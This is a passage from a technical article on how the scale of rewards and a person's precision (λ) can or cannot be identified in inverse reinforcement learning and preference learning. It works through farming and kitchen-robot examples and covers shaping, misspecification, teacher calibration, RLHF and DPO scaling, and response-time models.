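where the sum is over the next actions. Temperature now appears inside the values as well as in the choice rule. As in the Markov games, the policy doesn't change if we multiply both the rewards and τ by k.

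The table gives the log-odds of planting a fertile and an exhausted field under each model.

| Rewards | λ | Boltzmann-rational | Maximum-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 2.00, −0.50 | 2.14, −0.36 |
| Doubled | 0.5 | 4.00, −1.00 | 4.11, −0.89 |
| Doubled | 0.25 | 2.00, −0.50 | 2.14, −0.36 |

Doubling the rewards alone doubles a Boltzmann-rational agent's log-odds. A maximum-entropy agent's log-odds don't quite double, because the entropy bonus stays the same size while the rewards grow. In both models, also halving λ restores the original behaviour exactly.

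### What behaviour reveals when precision is known

Suppose an observer knows Heidi's λ, her discount factor and how planting and resting affect the field, but not her rewards. Her behaviour provides two log-odds, but there are four unknown rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, in general, n states and k actions give nk rewards but only n(k − 1) independent log-odds, which leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

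Potential shaping describes this freedom. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ(s) can be any number for each state. If Φ is 2 for a fertile field and 0 for an exhausted one, Heidi pays $2,000 in every season that starts with a fertile field and receives $1,000 whenever she leaves the field fertile for the next season. She discounts next season's $2,000 charge by half, so the $1,000 she receives now cancels it. Only the first season's charge remains, if the field starts out fertile, and she can't avoid it.

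Her rewards are now 4 for planting a fertile field, −1 for resting it, and 1 for either action on an exhausted field. Judging by these rewards, she seems to be a different person, who gets as much out of resting an exhausted field as out of planting it. But her long-run values for planting and resting are 6 and 2 on the fertile field and 3 and 4 on the exhausted one. The differences between the two actions are the same as before, so she behaves the same way.

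A second kind of freedom arises when the reward can depend on what happens after the action. Suppose planting an exhausted field left it fertile a quarter of the time. A reward of 1 regardless of the outcome would have the same average as a reward of 4 if the field became fertile and 0 if it didn't. Heidi's long-run values depend only on the average, so we can't tell from her choices which reward is correct. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a change that preserves these averages S′-redistribution. They prove that if λ (β in their paper) is known, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, as does a maximum-entropy policy.

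When λ is unknown, this list must also include multiplication by a positive constant. Behaviour depends only on the product λr, so the observer can treat λr as the reward, set λ to 1 and use the theorem to recover λr up to shaping and redistribution. Since λ could be any positive number, the scale of r remains unknown.

Without noise, the observer would learn much less. If Heidi always took the best action, her behaviour would show that planting was better on the fertile field and resting on the exhausted one, but the gaps could be any size. Because she makes mistakes, the observer also learns that the first gap is four times the second. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern in data where someone compares pairs of short sequences of events. If the noise in the comparisons follows the logit rule and λ is known, they reveal the reward of every possible step exactly, without even the ambiguity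 of shaping, whereas comparisons without noise reveal only an order. This advantage depends on the errors following the logit rule and on enough data to measure how often the person makes each one.

### Watching the agent under other conditions

In games, an observer could learn more about Row's payoffs by watching Row play against a different mixture of Left and Right. For a single agent, the observer could watch choices under a different discount factor or a change in how actions lead to new states. Suppose Ivan rents a field like Heidi's and has the same rewards and λ, but his lease ends after this season. His γ is effectively zero, so his log-odds of planting are 0.5 × 6 = 3 on a fertile field and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on an exhausted one.

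The table shows four combinations of rewards and λ that fit Heidi's behaviour equally well. The last column gives the log-odds that Ivan plants on a fertile field and on an exhausted one, as implied by each combination.

| Plant, fertile | Rest, fertile | Plant, exhausted | Rest, exhausted | λ | Ivan's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0, 0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5, 0.0 |
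| 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 3.0, 0.5 |
| 8 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.5, 0.0 |

Ivan's choices rule out the second and fourth rows, which come from potential shaping, but they can't separate the first from the third.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for maximum-entropy agents. They begin with a formula for every reward that could have produced an observed policy π:

r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

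Here v(s) is the value of state s, and the observer can choose it freely. Two agents with the same reward give two such expressions for r, one from each agent's policy, discount factor and values. Setting them equal produces linear equations in the unknown values. If the agents' circumstances differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

The constant is the same for every state and action and has no effect on behaviour. It is the only ambiguity left in the result because Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the temperature τ, which they write as λ. Every term in the equations is proportional either to τ or to the unknown values, so multiplying τ and those values by k gives another solution. The observer therefore recovers the reward in units of τ, as with the thief and the guard. Earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh used several environments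 without entropy and identified rewards only up to an added constant and a scale, and Cao and colleagues call the remaining scale ambiguity natural in that setting.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) expresses the requirement that circumstances differ enough as a condition on the rank of a matrix, which a researcher can check. When only the discount factor varies, the actions must affect the next state in sufficiently different ways. Heidi's field meets this condition because planting and resting lead to different states.

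Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents is enough when part of the state changes on its own. If Heidi enjoys rainy seasons for their own sake, her enjoyment adds to her reward whenever it rains. She can't affect the weather, so this part of her reward never affects her choices, and it wouldn't affect anyone else's either.

Satisfying the rank condition doesn't guarantee a good estimate, either. If we replace Ivan with a farmer whose γ is 0.45, that farmer's log-odds of planting an exhausted field differ from Heidi's by only 0.07. An observer would need about 1,800 seasons on exhausted fields from each farmer just to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.07. Cao and colleagues warn that solutions can be unstable in this way when the two agents' equations are nearly the same.

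Both papers also assume that the agents share one temperature. In Heidi and Ivan's case, the observer can check this. The state after planting is the same whichever field they start with, and so is the state after resting, so future payoffs cancel out when we compare an agent's log-odds on the two fields. The difference is 2.5 for both Heidi and Ivan. If Ivan were twice as precise as Heidi, his would be 5. The observer can therefore infer the ratio of their precisions, provided that a harvest is worth the same to both, but not either precision itself.

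A known payment would fix the scale, as Erin's bonus did. If Ivan gets $1,000 for resting an exhausted field, his log-odds of planting it fall from 0.5 to 0, so λ is 0.5 per thousand dollars. For Heidi, a permanent subsidy also makes it more valuable to have an exhausted field later. Planting leaves her with one, so her log-odds fall by only 0.33, and an observer who ignored the future would estimate λ as 0.33.

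### When the scale does not matter

For many purposes, an observer doesn't need the scale. All the rewards in the table above imply the same best plan for Heidi, and someone needs to know that plan to imitate a skilled agent or to build a machine that does the job better.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which false assumptions about an agent are harmless. By their stricter test, an assumption is harmless if the learnt reward ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. They prove that a wrong λ is the only error that passes this test for Boltzmann-rational agents. For maximum-entropy agents, the only harmless error is a wrong weight on entropy. In both cases, the mistake multiplies the learnt reward by a positive number. An observer who assumed that Heidi's λ was 1 would conclude that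 her crops were worth $3,000 and $500, but would still rank every way of running the farm correctly.

Under a weaker test, the learnt reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational passes this test whenever the agent gives every action a positive probability and takes the best actions most often in every state. The agent can therefore be more precise in some states than in others, although an observer who assumes a single λ would then misjudge the relative sizes of the rewards.

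Skalse and Abate also show that sensitivity to scale is hard to avoid. If a policy varies smoothly with the reward but does not depend on its scale, it must be the same for every reward. The same is true of quantal response models that are unaffected by the stakes.

Other errors are more serious. Suppose an observer knows Heidi's λ but wrongly believes that she ignores the future. From her log-odds of −0.5, the observer would infer that planting an exhausted field is worth $1,000 less to her than resting it, when it actually earns her $1,000 more. If she were in her last season, the observer would advise her to rest the field and she would lose a crop. Skalse and Abate prove that no model of the kinds discussed here is safe from wrong beliefs about how actions lead to new states, or from a wrong discount factor unless actions have no effect on what happens next. By their measure, even small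 mistakes can produce a reward as far from the true one as possible. These are worst cases. Potential shaping and redistribution leave many rewards to choose from, and an algorithm might happen to choose a good one.

However, behaviour can help identify the discount factor, though not the scale. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers several agents who share a reward but plan over different horizons. In its experiments with many agents, only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward. Wrong discount factors can therefore make it impossible to fit the data, whereas a wrong λ can always be offset by rescaling the reward.

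The reassuring results about λ also require that people discount exponentially, by the same factor γ for each step. Under hyperbolic discounting, which many psychologists think describes people better, a reward t steps away might have a weight of 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership that costs 1, exercise that costs 16 a step later, and benefits of 30 a step after that. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After buying, it is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person doesn't exercise. They prove that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't reveal enough to identify the best policy, even with unlimited data.

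### When the scale does matter

The scale matters once we combine the learnt reward with something measured in an outside unit. Suppose the local council charges Heidi a fee for leaving an exhausted field idle. Under her true rewards, resting the field is still the better choice if the fee is below $1,500. The observer who assumed a λ of 1 would put the limit at $750, because all the rewards that observer learnt are half their true size. At a fee of $1,000, this observer would tell her to plant when she should rest the field. Both observers agreed about the best plan before the fee, so nothing in her earlier behaviour would have revealed the mistake.

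Predicting behaviour at another level of precision can raise the same problem. If Heidi started using a planning tool that doubled her precision, an observer could double her log-odds without knowing λ and predict that she would rest an exhausted field 73 percent of the time instead of 62 percent. But if observers were told instead that her new λ is 1 per thousand dollars, the one who already believed it was 1 would expect no change.

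Adding up rewards across people is harder still. Suppose a village is considering an irrigation channel that would help Kate and hurt Leo. From their past choices, an observer calculates that λ times Kate's gain is 2 and λ times Leo's loss is 3. If the observer sets λ to 1 for both, the channel appears to do more harm than good. But if Kate's λ is 1 per thousand dollars and Leo's is 2, her gain is $2,000 and his loss is only $1,500. Setting λ to 1 for everyone gives more weight to precise people, whose choices follow their rewards more closely. Even after correcting for this, the village would be adding dollars, which measure welfare only if a dollar matters equally to both of them.

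### How a single agent differs from players in a game

The algebra is the same in both settings, but an opponent changes what we can infer from it. In Row and Column's game, the frequency of Up rose and then fell as λ grew, because Column's play was changing too. A Boltzmann-rational agent has no such feedback. We calculate Heidi's long-run values by assuming that she will act optimally in the future, so they don't depend on λ, and greater precision always makes the better action more likely.

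A maximum-entropy agent is closer to a player in a QRE, because the value it places on an exhausted field depends on how randomly it will act later, much as Row's expected payoffs depend on Column's noise. That is why its log-odds in the earlier table didn't simply double when the rewards doubled. The agent's future behaviour in a sense takes Column's place, but the agent has the same reward function and temperature at every step, so there is only one free scale.

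A game with two players has two free scales, one for each player's payoffs, and the observer needs a further assumption, such as that the game is zero-sum, to link them. The same issue arises in inverse reinforcement learning only when the observer combines data from several people. Treating the choices of two people, such as Heidi and Ivan, as evidence about one reward function requires the strong assumption that they share it.

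The largest practical difference is that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber chose the prizes, so they could express λ per dime, whereas in IRL the observer starts without knowing the reward. The problem becomes easier if the observer knows part of the reward. For example, if a crop on a fertile field sells for $6,000 and Ivan cares only about the money, his log-odds of 3 give a λ of 0.5 per thousand dollars.

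### Fixed precision in early algorithms

The first widely used methods that modelled agents as noisy assumed a fixed scale. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over rewards, whereas earlier methods chose a single one. They modelled the expert with a logit rule with fixed precision.

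In a Bayesian method, the value assumed for λ interacts with the prior. If it is ten times too high, the rewards that fit the behaviour are ten times too small. A prior concentrated on rewards of a certain size will then favour the wrong rewards, unless there is enough data to outweigh it. Even then, the data determine only the product of λ and the reward, as they did for Alice and Bob.

A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. When outcomes are deterministic, the probability of a sequence is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If one sequence's total reward is one unit higher than another's, the agent is e (about 2.7) times as likely to choose it. The formula has no separate precision parameter, and Cao and colleagues point out that this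 amounts to setting the temperature to 1.

This was a reasonable choice for Ziebart and colleagues because they wanted to reproduce a nearly optimal agent's behaviour, which doesn't depend on the normalization. It is harder to defend when researchers use the same methods to find out how much people care about something. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper distinguishes imitation, which needs a reward that produces the right behaviour, from the study of a person's preferences, which needs a reward that represents those preferences accurately.

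## Learning rewards from people whose precision is unknown

A household robot might learn what its owner wants from demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two ways of doing it, or the moments when the owner stops the robot. Researchers can model all three kinds of feedback with the logit rule. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers have often used the same fixed λ for every kind.

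### What mistakes reveal

An observer who knows λ can infer how much a person cares from their mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove this with a choice between an action worth θ, a positive whole number, and an action worth nothing. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, so the observer can't learn the size of θ from their choices. Someone who follows the logit rule takes it with a probability that differs for every θ.

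| θ | Perfectly rational | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 62% | 73% |
| 2 | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 100% | 82% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 98% |

An observer who knows which λ column applies can determine θ exactly from enough choices. The proof assumes that λ is known. If the observer doesn't know λ, a choice frequency of 88 percent could mean that θ is 2 or 4.

Chan and colleagues also simulated an agent in a grid with two goals and some holes. At the same λ, it behaved more like a perfectly rational agent when both goals were worth 4 than when both were worth 1. An observer who didn't know λ could conclude that the agent was more precise when it only valued the goals more. But the penalty for falling into a hole was always 10, and a known penalty can fix the unit, as Erin's bonus does.

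The best decision can depend on the sizes of rewards even when their order is known. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recommends conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80 percent application and 20 percent theory papers, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20 percent application and 80 percent benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth 6, the order of the three types would be the same, but the second conference would be better, with an average of 5.2 compared with 5.0 for the first.

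The system learns by asking professors to compare types of paper. A professor with a λ of 50 almost never errs, so the system learns only the order of the types from the answers. Freedman and colleagues note that a noisier professor can be more informative, but their noisy professor has a λ of 0.01. That professor would choose application papers over benchmark papers 50.75 percent of the time if application papers were worth 8, and 50.25 percent of the time if they were worth 6. The system would need about 10,000 answers just to reduce the standard error to that half-point difference.

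For a fixed difference in reward, answers are most informative about its size when the teacher has intermediate precision and picks the better option about 92 percent of the time. In simulations with 21 teachers whose precision λ ranged from 0 to 4, the algorithm in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) first queried precise teachers to determine which option was better, then noisier ones to determine by how much.

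### Calibrating on a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues estimate λ by giving people a reward function and asking them to act as if it were their own. In their simulations, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and the reward function assigns a value to each of four colours. They chose four calibration rewards at random and asked for feedback five times on each. They estimated a separate λ for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, choosing the value that made each type of feedback most probable. They then used these estimates and five more pieces of feedback to infer a reward they didn't know.

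When the simulated person was very noisy, fitting λ gave much better results than assuming a λ of 1, and nearly the same as knowing the true λ. Fitting λ also helped with some simulated people who didn't follow the logit rule. For example, Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who cared too little about the future and too much about the most intense moment. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is performance with the true reward and 1 is performance with random behaviour. Regret was 0.37 with a λ of 1, 0.11 with the fitted λ and 0.05 with a correct model of both biases. But fitting λ made little difference for people who were too optimistic about their chances.

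Ghosal and colleagues consider only reward vectors of length 1, so the reward can't shrink or grow to offset a wrong λ. Their results therefore don't contradict Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong λ only rescales the learned reward.

Suppose two items are worth 0.6 and 0.8, and a person with a λ of 1 compares each of them with an item worth 0. The table shows what an observer would estimate from unlimited answers, split equally between the two comparisons.

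| Assumed λ | Estimate, any length allowed | Estimate, length fixed at 1 | Ratio with fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2, 1.6 | 0.61, 0.79 | 1.31 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.60, 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.53, 0.85 | 1.60 |

The observer gets the right ratio with any assumed λ if the length is free. If it is fixed, assuming too high a λ distorts the ratio much more than assuming one that is too low. Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in regret and recommend guessing a low λ. They also show that the likelihood of the true reward after a mistake falls exponentially as the assumed λ rises, which matters most when there are only five pieces of feedback.

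The calibration reward gives λ a unit, as known money payoffs do in a laboratory game. This works only if λ stays the same when the person goes back to pursuing their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues tested their method on seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting λ on four of the rewards improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations, but helped little with comparisons, which were nearly free of errors. The results suggest that λ carries over from one assigned goal to another. Because the researchers assigned all five rewards, the study doesn't show whether λ also carries over to people's own goals.

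A fitted λ also can't correct a badly wrong model of the person. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating a biased person as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby without looking far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who assumes the logit rule would conclude that the person values the small reward nearly as much as the large one. In the simulations, identifying the right kind of bias often helped, even when the observer got its strength wrong.

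### Two teachers with one reward

Maya and Nick teach a kitchen robot what their household likes to eat. They want the same things but may differ in precision. The robot repeatedly asks each of them to choose between two dishes.

| | Soup over salad | Log-odds | Curry over salad | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 73% | 1.0 | 88% | 2.0 |
| Nick | 62% | 0.5 | 73% | 1.0 |

Maya's log-odds are twice Nick's for both pairs, so her λ must be twice his. Each teacher's log-odds for curry over salad are twice those for soup over salad, so curry's advantage over salad is twice as large as soup's. If the ratio of Maya's log-odds to Nick's had been different for the two pairs, the teachers couldn't have had the same rewards.

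The common level of λ is still unknown. To find it, the researcher asks Nick to choose dishes for an imaginary guest and tells him how many points each ingredient is worth to the guest. The last column of the table shows his log-odds of choosing a dish worth one point more than the alternative.

| Maya's λ | Nick's λ | Soup's advantage | Curry's advantage | Nick's log-odds for the guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
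| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |

All three rows fit the household's choices. If Nick picks the better dish for the guest 62 percent of the time, the second row is correct, and soup is worth one point more than salad. The researcher doesn't have to measure Maya's λ separately, because it is twice Nick's.

Freedman and colleagues use the same idea. They compare teachers' precision using each teacher's answers about the same pair of items, and a known range of possible utilities fixes the unit. The method also applies to different kinds of feedback from one person. If Maya's demonstrations and comparisons reflect the same rewards, the robot can learn how precise one is relative to the other, but it needs a calibration task or other outside information to learn either value of λ.

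Even the direction of the rewards depends on an assumption. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) gives each rater a separate multiplier, which can be negative for a rater who systematically picks the worse option. Reversing the signs of all the rewards and multipliers leaves every choice probability the same, so the analyst must assume that at least one rater usually picks the better option.

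Treating different teachers as one person can also distort relative rewards. Suppose soup's advantage is 1 and curry's is 2, but Maya's λ is 4 and Nick's is 0.25. On average, they choose soup 77 percent of the time and curry 81 percent. A single logit rule fitted to these averages would put curry's advantage at only 1.19 times soup's, instead of twice, because Maya is almost certain to choose either dish. Freedman and colleagues report that several well-known projects assumed a single teacher, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 percent of the time.

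Asking for numerical ratings doesn't remove the problem. According to *PEBS* (2026), some raters spread their ratings widely across a 0 to 100 scale while others keep theirs within a narrower range, so pooling the ratings mixes differences in how people use the scale with differences in reward.

### Precision that changes with the situation

People may be more precise in some situations than others. If λ can vary freely between situations, choices no longer reveal even relative rewards. Maya's log-odds of 1 for soup over salad and 2 for curry over salad could mean that curry's advantage is twice soup's, or that the advantages are equal and she thinks harder about curry. The robot learns only that she prefers both dishes to salad.

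Adding Nick's choices doesn't help. If we triple curry's advantage and divide both teachers' λ for that comparison by three, their choice probabilities stay the same. We need some restriction on how λ varies.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes both the reward and λ (written β) weighted sums of a state's features. The probability of a path depends on the product of λ and reward in each state, added up along the path. Suppose the features are x and y, the reward is x + 3y, and one person's λ is 2x + y. With enough variety in the paths, an observer can learn the product,

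(2x + y)(x + 3y) = 2x² + 7xy + 3y².

This product factors in only one way, up to a constant, but we can't tell which factor is the reward. Lerner notes that data from one person can't settle this and therefore combines data from several people who share a reward. If a second person's λ is x + y, the product is x² + 4xy + 3y². The factor common to both products is x + 3y, so this must be the reward, up to scale.

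The solution depends on the features. If every state has its own feature, λ and the reward can take any value in each state, and Maya and Nick's problem returns. Lerner recovered the parameters of a simulated agent in a small grid but did not run the main experiments planned for human data.

A researcher can instead set λ for each comparison using outside information. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts λ according to how faithfully a comparison is likely to reflect the person's true reward. A low λ reduces the influence of a single answer because it implies a higher chance of mistakes. But if the same pair is compared many times, a low λ also increases the estimated difference in reward.

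### Comparing responses from language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between pairs of language model responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices with the Bradley-Terry rule, which is the logit rule for two options. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives this rule from extreme-value errors in each rater's utility. Since reward models usually leave out the precision λ, the rewards they learn are in units of the raters' noise.

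The unit matters in the next step, when developers train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model. They subtract a penalty equal to a weight w times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models' response probabilities differ. For any two responses to the same prompt, the best policy satisfies

new log-odds = original log-odds + (difference in learned reward)/w.

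Suppose the original model produces two responses equally often, and raters prefer the first 73 percent of the time. The learned reward difference is 1. With w at 0.5, the new log-odds are 2, so among these two responses the model produces the first 88 percent of the time. Now suppose more careful raters have the same preferences but twice the λ. The learned difference doubles to 2, and with the same w, the model produces the first response 98 percent of the time. To get back to 88 percent, developers would have to raise w to 1.

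A penalty weight of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning in terms of what the raters want. Developers who choose w by looking at the trained model's behaviour don't need to know the unit, but the same w may be too weak or too strong with different raters.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that DPO's main setting, β, is the weight of the KL penalty divided by the scale of the raters' noise. A β of 0.1 could mean a weight of 0.1 and a noise scale of 1, or a weight of 0.05 and a noise scale of 0.5. The standard formula sets the noise scale to 1 by convention, and β is usually described as just the strength of the penalty.

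DPO's loss, which measures how badly the model fits the comparisons, depends only on β times the margin. The margin is how far training has shifted the model's log-odds towards the preferred response. Halving β and doubling the margin leaves the loss unchanged, just as moving along the ridge left the likelihood unchanged. Kruzhilov found training runs whose loss curves were nearly identical but whose KL divergence from the original model differed several-fold.

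β also affects how fast the model learns. A smaller β should let the model move further, but it shrinks each training step. With the learning rate fixed, Kruzhilov measured a final divergence of 0.54 per token at a β of 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002, but the model hardly moved at very small values of β.

Results that compare noise with differences in reward avoid the problem of units. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a limit on how well a model can do with a finite amount of feedback, and this limit depends on the noise scale divided by the spread of the true rewards.

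### Response times as extra evidence

The time people take to choose can provide information that their choices don't. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a barrier at +a for one option or −a for the other. The evidence moves towards the better option at an average rate of D per second, which the model sets equal to the difference in reward. The log-odds of choosing the better option are 2aD, so λ is 2a, and the average decision time is a·tanh(aD)/D.

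A cautious person has a high barrier and is slower but more accurate. The table gives two explanations for Nick's lower log-odds of choosing soup.

| | Barrier (a) | Evidence per second (D) | Log-odds of soup | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 3.7 seconds |
| Nick, if he is less cautious | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 second |
| Nick, if his evidence is weaker | 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 3.9 seconds |

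An observer needs Nick's response times as well as his choices to tell the last two rows apart. If we score a choice of soup as +1 and a choice of salad as −1, the average score divided by the average response time equals D/a. Half the log-odds of choosing soup equals aD. Multiplying the two gives D², so the observer can calculate D and then a.

However, doubling the evidence per second, the noise and the barrier together changes neither choices nor response times, so the model fixes a unit by assuming that noise alone would give the evidence a standard deviation of 1 after one second. It also assumes that a reward difference of 1 produces one unit of evidence per second. If Nick's times match the third row, he may care half as much about soup as Maya does, or he may be half as sensitive to the same reward difference. We can therefore use response times to tell how much of a difference in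 λ comes from caution, but not to separate sensitivity from payoff scale.

Response times can also make estimates more accurate when choices are nearly certain. With a barrier of 2, a person whose evidence grows by 2 per second and one whose evidence grows by 4 both choose the better option more than 99.9 percent of the time, but the first takes one second on average and the other takes half a second. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the error of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of estimates that also use response times grows much more slowly. They treat the barrier as known in their main analysis and show that if it is unknown, their method estimates D/a instead of D.

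Their experiments used synthetic and partly synthetic data. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that people's response times often correlate with the utility differences that models learn from choices. For language models, the main difficulty is that raters must read the responses before choosing. Sawarni and colleagues allow for a delay before the decision begins and note that in language tasks this delay may depend on the text. If one pair of responses takes 20 seconds longer to read than another, a half-second difference in decision time will be hard to detect.
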